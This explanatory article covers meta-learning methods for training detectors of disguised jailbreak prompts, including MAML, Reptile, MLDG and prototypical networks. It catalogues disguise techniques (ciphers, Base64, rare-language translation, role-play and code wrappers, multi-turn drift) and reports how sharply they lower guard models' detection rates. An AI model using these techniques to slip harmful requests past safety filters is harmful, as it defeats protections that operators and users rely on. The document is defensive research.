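# Meta-learning for detecting disguised harmful prompts to language models

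## What is a disguised harmful prompt, and what must a detector do with it?

Companies train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get such help anyway. Many jailbreaks disguise the request by putting it in another form, such as a cipher or a scene in a story, so that it no longer looks like the requests the model learned to refuse. Operators therefore often put a detector in front of the main model. The detector labels each prompt harmful or harmless, and the main model answers only those labelled harmless. But detectors learn from examples, and the examples contain only disguises that somebody has already noticed. Meta-learning is a set of methods for training a system to learn new tasks, such as recognising a new disguise, from very few examples.

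A disguise is useful to an attacker only if the main model can still understand the request underneath. It often can, because a model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers. As a result, the model understands some inputs that it never learned to refuse. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, trace the name for this gap, "mismatched generalization", to a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. A detector can have the same gap, and if it is much smaller than the model it protects, it may not understand the disguised text at all.

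### Kinds of disguise

Most published techniques fall into five broad kinds.

- Encodings and ciphers replace the characters of the request by a fixed rule, as Base64 (a standard way of writing data in letters and digits) and the Caesar cipher do; milder versions swap in look-alike letters or insert invisible characters.
- Translation into a rare language such as Zulu exploits the thin coverage of that language in safety training.
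- Role-play templates wrap the request in a persona, a story or a set of invented rules under which a harmful answer seems to be in order.
- Embedding in code presents the request as part of a program.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation, either as a series of innocent-looking questions or as a slow drift from a harmless topic to a harmful one.

Researchers classify disguise techniques differently. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) sorts 13 techniques into three categories and groups rare languages with encodings. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also groups rare languages with encodings, but gives code its own category. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds prompts found by automatic search, some of which end in apparent gibberish.

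The useful unit for training a detector is narrower than any of these kinds. It is the disguise family, a group of harmful prompts that share one technique, such as one cipher or one role-play template. Whether a disguise counts as new depends on how narrowly the families are defined. Suppose a detector has trained on a Caesar cipher that shifts the alphabet by three places. A test that treats a shift of seven as a new family will probably overstate the detector's ability to handle new disguises.

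Multi-turn attacks fit this scheme badly because each prompt in them can look harmless on its own. *SoK* (2026), a later survey that covers only multi-turn jailbreaks, notes that detecting some of them requires linking evidence across separate sessions. Most of the detectors that Wang and colleagues list judge one prompt or one response at a time.

### Kinds of detector

The simplest kind of detector is a text classifier, a small neural network that takes the prompt and returns a score. The operator picks a threshold, and any prompt that scores above it counts as harmful.

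A guard model is itself a language model. The best known is Meta's Llama Guard. Its much-studied third version has 8 billion parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output). Llama Guard receives the prompt inside a fixed set of instructions and generates either "safe" or "unsafe", adding a category of harm if the prompt is unsafe. An operator can also instruct a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, to judge the prompt.

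As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that turns these numbers, rather than the text itself, into a score. It takes little compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model does not have.

The three kinds of detector have different weaknesses. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares all three and found that a probe's detection rate on jailbreaks was 30.6 percentage points higher than a guard model's, while the two wrongly flagged similar shares of harmless prompts (3.7% and 3.0%). The guard model did better on harmful requests in ordinary conversation, its usual task, where it caught 97.4% and the probe caught 64.7%. Larger and more general models tend to be better at detecting disguised prompts. Waibl and colleagues ran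 33 detectors from 17 developers and found that general-purpose models had a higher median detection rate than specialised detectors on three of four jailbreak datasets. However, the general-purpose models were slower, and the closed frontier models among them cost ten to a hundred times as much.

### The same requests, plain and disguised

Disguising a harmful request can make a detector much less likely to catch it. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 100 harmful requests in plain English from the public dataset Aegis and rewrote each one three ways, using a template, a code wrapper or Base64. Llama Guard caught 72 of the plain requests, but only 50 in the template, 20 in code and 12 in Base64.

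With 100 prompts per condition, each figure could be off by up to about ten points in either direction, which is far too little to explain a fall from 72 to 12. The test also covers only one technique per kind and one guard model, which Meta has since replaced with a newer version. The Base64 result, at least, seems to hold in a larger sample. Using 1,879 harmful requests, the same group's *DecipherGuard* paper reports that Llama Guard caught 2.55% under Base64 and 4.84% under a Caesar cipher.

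### Unread, or read and misjudged

A detector can miss a disguised harmful prompt because it can't read the text, or because it recognizes the harmful content but still returns "safe". More training on verdicts should help with the second problem, but it won't help with the first until the text is made readable to the detector.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, used guard models' activations to try to distinguish failures to read a disguised request from failures to act on its content. They encoded 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics in 19 ways, then gave them to Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, a similar model. They fitted a probe to each guard's activations on the plain requests and applied it unchanged to those on the encoded versions. If the probe signals harm but the guard returns "safe", the harmful content was present in the guard's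 activations and the error was in its verdict.

Zhang and colleagues could show this second failure clearly for only one encoding, text with invisible characters between the letters. The two guards blocked 83 and 71 of the 100 harmful requests in this encoding. In roughly 8 and 7 more cases, the guard let the request through although the harmful content was detectable in its activations. Neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100 requests in true ciphers, and neither blocked any in Base64. They report those cases as unmeasured rather than concluding that the guards could not read the ciphers, because a simple probe may miss content that a model stores in a more complicated way.

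Their caution came from a first analysis, in which the probe seemed to find harmful content in 77% of the requests under one Caesar cipher, none of which Llama Guard had blocked. But the general model from which Meta built Llama Guard could not decode that cipher, so the probe was very likely responding to surface features of the text. Harmful requests in the dataset were longer on average than harmless ones, for example, and a cipher preserves that difference. A conventional significance test had accepted the probe's readings on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. Further controls reduced these counts to 3 and 4.

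*DecipherGuard* applies a separate remedy to each failure. For unreadable text, Yang and colleagues added a step that tries to restore plain English before the prompt reaches Llama Guard. This step decodes Base64, tries every shift of the Caesar cipher until a language detector recognises English, and sends Zulu to a translation service. For role-play templates, which are readable but which Llama Guard misclassifies, they fine-tuned the guard.

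Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on new examples. Adjusting all 8 billion weights is costly, and it can spoil things that the model already does well. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with h rows and h columns, the corrected matrix is

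W_new = W + AB,

where A has h rows and only r columns, B has r rows and h columns, and training changes nothing except A and B. *DecipherGuard* uses r = 8, and h in Llama Guard is 4,096, so A and B together hold 65,536 numbers against nearly 16.8 million in W. Over the whole model the correction comes to about 4 million numbers, or 0.05% of the guard's size. Training it on 940 disguised prompts took 58 minutes on two graphics cards.

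Llama Guard alone caught 57.65% of the disguised prompts across ten disguise techniques. It caught 76.23% with the decoding step, 92.31% with LoRA and 94.05% with both. The LoRA figure is higher than the division of labour between decoding and LoRA suggests. Three of the ten techniques were Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu. If LoRA had made no difference to those three and caught every prompt in the other seven, the total would have been about 74%. So the fine-tuned guard must have flagged most of the encoded and translated prompts without the decoding step.

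With fewer than a hundred training examples per technique, the detector more likely learned to flag anything that looks like Base64 or a cipher than to read the disguised prompts. The experiment cannot show which it learned, because its 2,000 harmless prompts were all ordinary, undisguised instructions. This matters for any detector that adapts to new disguises from a few examples, since the look of a disguise is much easier to learn than the content it hides.

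The missing control is a set of harmless requests in the same disguise. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues sent four chat models both harmful and harmless requests written in look-alike letters. All four refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful requests. But Llama 3.1 8B also refused 99% of the harmless ones, up from 10% in plain text, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 30% of them. Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests under that disguise, and a test with only harmful prompts would have ranked it at the top.

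### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags. The 72, 50, 20 and 12% in the *AdaptiveGuard* test are recalls, although that paper uses the term "defense success rate". The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

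AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to detectors that return a score. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Attack success rate measures the whole defended system, as the share of attack prompts that get past the defences and obtain a harmful answer. It can be much lower than the share the detector misses, because the main model may still refuse.

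An operator can learn little from these numbers without the base rate, the proportion of attacks in real traffic. Suppose that 1,000,000 prompts arrive and 100 of them are disguised attacks. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 of the attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is correct, although the same detector would look excellent on a typical balanced test set.

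| | Test set: 100 harmful, 100 harmless | Traffic: 100 harmful, 999,900 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 1 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

This detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless prompts, for even half of its alarms to be correct.

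Real detectors follow the same pattern. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested two text classifiers for prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model processes. Their precision was 89% and 81% with 10 attacks per 100 prompts, but would be 7% and 4% with one attack per 1,000. Precision can be this low even when a detector has a respectable AUROC. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents that attackers have taken over, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 0.4% at one attack per 1,000 cases.

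The choice of harmless prompts matters about as much as their number. That same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. In the experiment with the 19 encodings, Llama Guard 3 flagged 23 of the 100 harmless requests before any encoding, and WildGuard flagged 45, because those requests touched on the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones. A false-positive rate measured on bland prompts is therefore likely to be too low. For a detector of disguises, the relevant harmless prompts include those from people who use Base64, Zulu or role-play for innocent reasons.

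When a new disguise appears, the defender at first has only a few examples for raising recall on it, and can tolerate few extra false alarms. Meta-learning would prepare a detector for this by training it on many known families of disguise. For each family, the detector adapts to a few labelled prompts and is then scored on others from the same family. This is meant to make the detector better at adapting, so that a few examples are enough for a family it was not trained on.

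## What would it mean to train a detector to learn new disguises quickly?

Ordinary training gives a detector a set of weights that stays in use, while meta-training gives it a starting set that it adapts to each new disguise. The methods come from work on image recognition and simulated robots, and they apply to any model that learns by small changes to its weights.

### Tasks, support sets and query sets

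In meta-learning, a task is a small learning problem with its own data. Here each disguise family supplies one task, which is to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when both are in that disguise. The detector adapts on a small support set of prompts, and the trainer then scores it on a query set of other prompts from the same family. During meta-training, the trainer has labels for both sets. When a new family appears in real traffic, the operator has labels only for the support set, and the query set consists of the prompts that arrive next.

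"K-shot" classification means K labelled examples of each class. A five-shot support set for a cipher would hold five harmful requests and five harmless ones, all written in the cipher. Without harmless examples in both the support and query sets, the detector could get a perfect score by flagging anything in the cipher. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) organised the training data for *MetaAdvDet*, a detector of manipulated images, in the same way, with one type of attack per task.

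Formal accounts of meta-learning, such as the short one in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022), assume that the training tasks are drawn independently from a single distribution. For a detector, this would be a distribution over disguise families, and the hope is that future families will come from it too. That is a strong assumption, because attackers have a reason to invent disguises unlike the known ones.

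Meta-learning also treats each whole task as one training example, so 10,000 prompts spread over ten families count as ten examples.

### The two objectives

Let w be the detector's adjustable weights and L(w; D) its average loss on a set D of labelled prompts. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the detector assigns to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

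Joint training pools the families. If D_i contains all the labelled prompts from family i, it looks for the w that minimises

average over i of L(w; D_i).

For meta-training, let U(w; S) be the weights that result from starting at w and adapting on a support set S, for instance by a few steps of fine-tuning. With S_i and Q_i as the support and query sets of family i, meta-training minimises

average over i of L(U(w; S_i); Q_i).

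Joint training scores the weights w directly, whereas meta-training scores them only after adaptation, so w itself can perform badly without penalty. The query prompts must differ from the support prompts, because otherwise a detector could do well by memorising the ten support prompts.

An operator can also fine-tune a jointly trained detector on a new support set, so the fair comparison is between meta-trained and jointly trained detectors after both are fine-tuned on the same few examples. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) expected joint training followed by fine-tuning to remain a strong baseline for meta-learning, and their analysis, discussed below, gives a reason.

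In meta-training, each query set comes from the same family as its support set, so the objective also doesn't penalise an adapted detector for forgetting the other families or for flagging ordinary traffic more often. To penalise false alarms, a trainer would have to mix ordinary prompts into the query sets.

### MAML, step by step

The best-known method of this kind is MAML, or model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. It adapts a model by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and a step of gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. (A detector can also adapt with its weights unchanged, for example by reading the support set as part of its input.)

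Applied to disguises, one round of MAML would go as follows.

1. Draw a few families at random, say a Caesar cipher, a role-play template and Zulu.
2. For each family i, make a copy of the current weights w.
3. Adapt the copy on the support set. With a single step of size α, this gives w_i' = w − α∇L(w; S_i).
4. Compute the adapted copy's loss on the query set, L(w_i'; Q_i).
5. Add up the query losses, work out how the sum would change if the *original* w were slightly different, and move w a small step in the direction that lowers it.
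6. Throw the copies away and start again.

Researchers call step 3 the inner loop and step 5 the outer loop. When a new family appears after training, the operator runs steps 2 and 3 on that family's support set and deploys the adapted copy.

Finn and colleagues tested this on Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network must tell apart five kinds of object that were absent from its training. With one labelled picture of each kind, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy, against 28.9% for a conventionally trained network fine-tuned on the same pictures. Guessing would give 20%. With five pictures of each kind, the figures were 63.1% and 49.8%. These networks were small and started from random weights, whereas a guard model starts from a pretrained language model, so the conventional baseline would probably be harder to beat.

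### A one-parameter example

The difference between the two objectives shows up in a detector with a single weight and two families. Let the losses be

L_A(w) = 0.5w² and L_B(w) = 1.5(w − 4)².

The best weight is 0 for family A and 4 for family B, and the loss is three times as steep for B as for A. For simplicity, each family's support and query sets have the same loss, so the example leaves out the problem of learning from a small, unrepresentative set of prompts.

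Joint training minimises L_A + L_B. The slope of the sum is w + 3(w − 4), which is zero at w = 3. This is closer to 4 than to 0 because an error on B adds more to the loss than an equal error on A.

The detector now takes one inner step of size 0.3 before it is scored. On A the slope is w, so the step takes w to 0.7w and closes 30% of the distance to the best weight. On B the slope is 3(w − 4), so the same step size closes 90% of the distance. The losses after adaptation are 0.245w² on A and 0.015(w − 4)² on B. Their sum is lowest where 0.49w + 0.03(w − 4) = 0, which gives w ≈ 0.23.

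After one step, the summed loss is 2.22 from the jointly trained start and 0.23 from the meta-trained one, but before the step it is 6.0 and 21.3, respectively. Almost all of the 21.3 comes from B. The detector learns A slowly but can learn B in a single step, so meta-training puts the start next to A, which leaves the loss on B very high until examples of B arrive. A start chosen for fast adaptation can therefore be much worse than an ordinary one before any examples are available, and every new disguise has a period when there are none.

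A trainer can soften this trade-off by adding a fraction of the pre-adaptation loss to the objective. If that fraction is one tenth, the best starting point in the example moves to about 1.43, where the summed loss is 10.9 before the adaptation step and 0.60 after it. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) applies MAML-style training to a language model and includes such a term, an ordinary language-modelling loss on the starting weights.

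Two changes to the example show when meta-training stops helping. The first is to let the detector adapt for more inner steps. After five steps, the jointly trained start has a loss of 0.13, while the meta-trained start is below 0.001. After ten steps, the jointly trained start's loss falls to 0.004. So the choice of start matters most when the detector can take only a few steps.

The other change is a new family that doesn't resemble the old ones. Suppose family C has its best weight at 4, like B, but is as slow to learn as A, so its loss is 0.5(w − 4)². After one step, the loss on C is 0.245 from the jointly trained start and 3.48 from the meta-trained start. The meta-trained start does worse because it was chosen for families where a best weight near 4 goes with quick learning, and C is slow to learn.

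The example also contains a conflict, because no single weight is right for both families. Finn and colleagues devised an experiment with sine waves that makes such a conflict as severe as possible, and Nichol and colleagues used a slightly modified version. Each task is to predict a sine wave with its own height and offset from a few points on it. In Nichol and colleagues' version, the average of all the waves is zero everywhere, so a jointly trained network learns to predict zero, which is useless. A meta-trained network also predicts roughly zero at first, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a wave, its predictions closely match that wave.

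Disguise families contradict each other much less than that. A request for help with fraud is harmful whether it's written in Base64 or Zulu, and a large enough detector could in principle label every known family correctly with one set of weights. So there is a good solution for joint training to find, and it's unclear how much meta-training could improve on it.

### The second-order term and two shortcuts

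Step 5 of MAML is the expensive one. The query loss depends on the adapted weights, which in turn depend on the starting weights, and the outer loop has to trace the effect back through the adaptation. With one inner step, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient with respect to w as

(I − αH) ∇L(w'; Q),

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the support loss, the matrix of its second derivatives at w. The right-hand factor gives the direction in which a change to the adapted weights would raise the query loss. The left-hand factor is the second-order term, and it measures how much of a change in the start survives adaptation. In the one-parameter example H is 1 for A and 3 for B, so the factor is 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. Moving the start by one unit moves the adapted weight by only 0.1 on B, and that is why B has so little influence on where MAML puts the start.

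First-order MAML drops the second-order term and treats the left-hand factor as 1. It still differs from joint training because it computes the query gradient at the adapted weights. In the example it settles at w = 1.2, between the two earlier answers. Finn and colleagues found that the shortcut lost almost no accuracy on Mini-ImageNet (48.1% against 48.7% for the full method with one picture per class, and no difference with five), while the network computations ran roughly 33% faster. Nichol and colleagues report a larger loss on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. When the network had to tell 20 characters apart after seeing one drawing of each, first-order MAML scored 89.4% and the full method 95.8%. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the first-order method also lacks a general guarantee of convergence.

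Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler still. The trainer picks a family, takes k ordinary gradient steps on it to get from w to w', and then moves the start part of the way towards the result:

w ← w + ε(w' − w), with ε between 0 and 1.

Reptile has no query set and no outer gradient. With one inner step (k = 1), it is the same as joint training on average, but with more steps it gives a different result. Nichol and colleagues explained the difference by expanding the updates of MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile in powers of the step size α. Each update has one part that lowers the average loss, as joint training does, and another that makes the gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions. If two batches of prompts in one cipher have similar gradients, a step on the first also lowers the loss on the second, which is what learning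 a cipher from a few examples requires. With two batches, the weight of the second part relative to the first is 2α for MAML, α for first-order MAML and α/2 for Reptile. The approximation holds only while the inner steps are small and few.

Ordinary training by gradient descent also takes many small steps on different batches, so by the same argument it produces some of this effect without meta-learning. Nichol and colleagues gave this as their reason for taking joint training plus fine-tuning seriously.

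In the one-parameter example, the methods follow the order the expansion predicts. The last column gives the loss after one inner step in every row, including the rows for Reptile, which trains with more than one.

| Method | Starting weight | Summed loss before adaptation | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, or Reptile with k = 1 | 3.00 | 6.0 | 2.22 |
| Reptile with k = 2 | 2.64 | 6.3 | 1.74 |
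| Reptile with very large k | 2.00 | 8.0 | 1.04 |
| First-order MAML | 1.20 | 12.5 | 0.47 |
| MAML | 0.23 | 21.3 | 0.23 |

With very large k, Reptile ends up halfway between the two best weights. Nichol and colleagues argue informally that, in general, Reptile moves toward a point close to the solutions of all the tasks.

The choice between first-order MAML and Reptile may depend on how many prompts each family has. First-order MAML did significantly worse in the Omniglot experiments when its query batch overlapped with the batches used for adaptation, so a trainer has to set some prompts aside. Reptile can use all of them. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025), which studies people who run several accounts under false identities, uses Reptile because it performs similarly to MAML and needs less computation. However, *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes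 Reptile's theoretical basis as somewhat weaker and its performance as a bit worse in some settings.

### The cost when the detector is a language model

If the trainer of an 8-billion-weight guard model meta-trains only a LoRA correction as small as *DecipherGuard*'s, about 4 million numbers, then w in the formulas stands for only that correction. At two bytes per number, a copy of it for each family takes about 8 megabytes, while a copy of the whole model would take 16 gigabytes. Step 2 of MAML, which is a serious burden when all the weights change, therefore takes very little extra memory.

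LoRA helps much less with the memory that the outer loop needs. To compute a gradient, the software has to store intermediate results from the pass through the network, and that pass uses the frozen weights too. Full MAML has to keep these results for every inner step until it finishes the outer update, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of inner steps. The software never writes out the full Hessian, which would have 16 trillion entries for 4 million parameters, but it needs an extra backward pass to compute the Hessian's effect on the gradient.

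MAML is nevertheless feasible at this scale. *PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) trained LoRA weights with an inner and an outer loop on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It ran all the inner steps but backpropagated through only the last few, which saved memory and made the outer gradient slightly less accurate. Its inner loop learns the content of a long document without labelled examples, so the results are weak evidence of how well a detector would do.

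Another way to save memory is to take only one inner step. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) does this with LoRA weights and learns the step sizes together with their starting values. Learned step sizes can matter a lot. In the one-parameter example, a start of 0 and a step size of one third would bring the loss on both families to zero after one step.

The shortcuts remove most of the remaining computational overhead. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) uses first-order MAML on shared LoRA weights. In practice, this means training treats the adapted weights as if they didn't depend on the starting weights, so the software needs to keep records for only one step at a time. Reptile needs only ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and a subtraction.

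Reptile, the method that needs the least compute, still outperformed ordinary LoRA training on models of this size in *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (Zhang, Snell and Griffiths, 2025). The paper compared the two on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. In the main setting, the models trained on 34 text-classification tasks and were tested on 15 others, after five gradient steps on each new task. Reptile reached 73.0% accuracy on Llama 3, against 71.6% for ordinary LoRA, and 72.9% on Qwen2, against 66.3%. It scored higher on both models in all five test settings, by between 0.1 and 6.6 percentage points.

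One control used ordinary LoRA training but presented the data one task at a time, with five steps on each task. It reached 74.5% on Llama 3, better than Reptile, though Reptile beat it in the other nine comparisons. Some of Reptile's benefit may still come from grouping the data by task, which a trainer can do without meta-learning. The tasks were also more varied than disguise families, where the detector always has to judge whether a prompt is harmful.

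Adapting a trained detector takes little computing time, whichever method produced its starting weights. A few gradient steps on ten prompts should take minutes at most, since *DecipherGuard*'s whole training run took under an hour. The main benefit of meta-training would be that an operator could need fewer labelled prompts and less time to collect them.

### Training for families with no examples

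MAML and Reptile both need a support set from the new family. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to the case where no support set is available, using a method called meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG). A domain is a source of data with its own statistics. For a detector, each disguise family would be a domain.

In every round of training, MLDG splits the known families at random into two groups, say nine for practice and one to stand in for a new family. It takes a trial step on the nine, measures the loss of the resulting weights on the tenth, and then updates the original weights to lower both losses. If F is the loss on the practice families and G the loss on the stand-in, the objective is

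F(w) + βG(w − α∇F(w)),

where β sets the importance of the stand-in. The formula has second derivatives in it, as MAML's does. For small α it is approximately

F(w) + βG(w) − αβ ∇F(w)·∇G(w).

The last term is the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when they point in similar directions. A change to the weights that improves detection in Base64 therefore counts for more if it also improves detection in Zulu.

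MAML and Reptile favour agreement between gradients from the same family of disguises, while MLDG favours agreement between gradients from different families. MLDG should therefore push a detector towards features that all disguised harmful prompts share, since only those can help with a family it has never seen. A MAML-trained detector can rely on features peculiar to one cipher, because it will get examples of that cipher.

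Both kinds of training are called meta-learning, and both are "episodic", meaning that each round imitates the situation the model will face in use. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) distinguishes them by how many examples the model gets from the new domain, zero for MLDG and a few for MAML. For detectors, this is the difference between zero-shot detection and few-shot adaptation, and a good result in one is not evidence that the detector will do well in the other.

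MLDG also has to compete with joint training, which pools all the data and ignores the domains. Li and colleagues reported the best results at the time on an image benchmark with several domains, but they acknowledged that joint training can outperform many methods designed for domain generalization. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020), which builds on MLDG, makes the same point about earlier published methods and adds that researchers had not always run the comparison.

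An operator can use different weights before and after adaptation to a new disguise. A detector trained jointly or with MLDG can stay in service until somebody has labelled a few prompts in the new disguise and a MAML-trained correction has adapted to them. The correction can then take over for that family. Keeping both takes very little storage, at about 8 megabytes per LoRA correction, and the MAML start, which performs poorly before adaptation, is never used on real traffic in that state.

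## Can a detector adapt to a new disguise without changing its weights?

MAML and Reptile adapt a detector by gradient descent, so the operator has to test and deploy new weights for each new disguise. Other methods keep the trained weights fixed and treat the support set as an input. The operator stores a few labelled prompts, or something computed from them, and the detector uses this stored data to classify each new prompt. Meta-training works as before, except that the detector uses the support set as input instead of taking gradient steps on it.

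### Prototypes

Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced one of the simplest methods of this kind in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). A network f, called the embedding, turns each prompt into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The detector averages the points of the harmful support examples to get a harmful prototype, c_harmful, and does the same with the harmless examples to get c_harmless. It then classifies a new prompt x by its squared distance d to each prototype:

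p(harmful | x) = exp(−d(f(x), c_harmful)) / [exp(−d(f(x), c_harmful)) + exp(−d(f(x), c_harmless))].

This is a softmax, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A prompt halfway between the prototypes gets a probability of 0.5.

Adapting to a new disguise family therefore requires computing two averages, with no further training. The trainer adjusts f beforehand, over many families, so that query prompts land close to the right prototype. This takes much less compute than full MAML because there is no inner loop of gradient steps to backpropagate through, though researchers have since questioned how much the episodic training itself contributes.

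A prototype averaged from only a few examples is noisy. With five examples per class, the typical error in each coordinate is about 45% of the spread among individual prompts. This error affects classification least when f puts harmful and harmless prompts far apart compared with that spread.

### Harmless prompts in the same disguise

Suppose f returns only two features, u, which measures how encoded a prompt looks, and v, which measures how harmful its intent is. An operator has collected a few harmful requests in a new cipher, and their prototype is at (4, 4). For the harmless class, the operator uses ordinary unencoded prompts, whose prototype is at (0, 0).

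Someone now sends a harmless prompt in the cipher, and f maps it to (4, 1). Its squared distance is 9 from the harmful prototype and 17 from the harmless one, so the detector calls it harmful with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 0.9997. If the operator replaces the plain harmless examples with harmless examples in the cipher, the harmless prototype moves to (4, 0). The prompt's squared distance from that prototype drops to 1, and the probability of "harmful" falls to 0.0003.

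Multiplying out the squares shows what happened. With plain harmless examples, the logarithm of the odds that a prompt is harmful is

8u + 8v − 32,

so the detector gives the look of the cipher as much weight as the intent. With harmless examples in the cipher it is

8v − 16,

and the look of the cipher has dropped out.

A mixture of plain and encoded harmless examples gives results in between. The table shows the probability of "harmful" for three prompts, with the harmful prototype at (4, 4) throughout.

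| Harmless support examples | Harmless, encoded (4, 1) | Harmful, encoded (4, 4) | Harmful, plain (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plain | 0.9997 | >0.9999 | 0.50 |
| Nine plain for each encoded | 0.993 | >0.9999 | 0.54 |
| Half plain, half encoded | 0.018 | >0.9999 | 0.98 |
| All encoded | 0.0003 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 |

The second row is the likely case in practice, because an operator's harmless prompts are mostly plain text and a few encoded ones barely change the average. The support set needs enough harmless prompts in the same disguise to change that average. For a cipher or a role-play template, once somebody has worked out the technique, the operator can easily make these prompts by applying it to harmless requests.

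Meta-training could reduce this dependence. If every training family contained harmful and harmless prompts in the same disguise, u would never help to tell the classes apart within a task, and representing it strongly in f would do little to lower the training loss. An operator who had only plain harmless examples for the next family might then do less damage to detection by using them. I know of no test of this on prompts, and the benefit would depend on the new disguise resembling the old ones enough for f to represent it weakly too.

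The example also assumes that f can measure v through the cipher. If it can't, the two encoded prototypes differ only by chance or by surface features, and better support examples don't help.

### Distances in a model's own activations

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (December 2025) describes the closest thing to a prototype detector for jailbreaks, in models that take images as well as text. The method uses the protected model's own activations at the last position of the input, just before the model starts to answer, instead of training a separate embedding. For LLaVA, one of the models in the study, a small network with about a million weights reduces 4,096 activations from a middle layer to 256 numbers. Training this network pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes the centre of the harmful examples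 away from the centre of the harmless ones.

The detector's score is the distance to the nearest harmless data minus the distance to the nearest harmful data. One version, MCD, treats each training dataset as a separate cluster and measures distance relative to the cluster's spread in each direction. This avoids the averaging problem in the table, because plain and encoded harmless prompts could each have their own centre. The other version, KCD, compares the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless and harmful training examples, without using clusters.

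The paper gives a good reason for training on both harmless and harmful inputs. JailDAM, an earlier detector, learns only from harmless inputs and flags whatever looks unlike them. When the test included unfamiliar kinds of harmless data, such as questions about medical images, JailDAM's precision fell from 94.9% to 56.9%, while its recall barely changed. In a separate comparison, adding a second model trained on harmful inputs raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. MCD reached an AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA, on a test set that included a type of attack absent from its training. It caught 97.2% of the attacks but also flagged 15.2% of the harmless inputs, so an operator would need a much stricter threshold for real traffic.

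The study next tested how quickly the detectors adapt to multi-turn attacks. It added between 0 and 50 of these attacks to the training data, tested on a fixed set of 100, and repeated each condition five times. With no examples, both versions failed, with a reported accuracy of 11.2%. With 5 to 10 examples, performance improved sharply, and precision on the original datasets held up. The gains levelled off at roughly 5 to 15 examples.

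This is encouraging for few-shot adaptation, but the accuracy of 11.2% suggests that nearly all the test cases were attacks. A detector that misses nearly every attack would still score about 50% if half the cases were harmless. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the detector handles harmless conversations that develop in a similar way, which are the counterpart of harmless prompts in a cipher.

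The result also comes from a detector that the researchers refitted without meta-training. They kept the protected model fixed but added the new examples to the small network's training data. For KCD, most of the gain probably came from this refitting. If the test used the default setting, five new examples could not supply the 50th-nearest harmful neighbour, so they must have helped mainly by changing the 256 features. To justify its extra training, a meta-trained detector would have to outperform this kind of refitting, which takes little compute.

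The paper offers a theoretical explanation for why so few examples are enough. For a single new attack type, its bound on the number of examples is

n ≥ C · (r + 1)/ε² · ln(2/δ),

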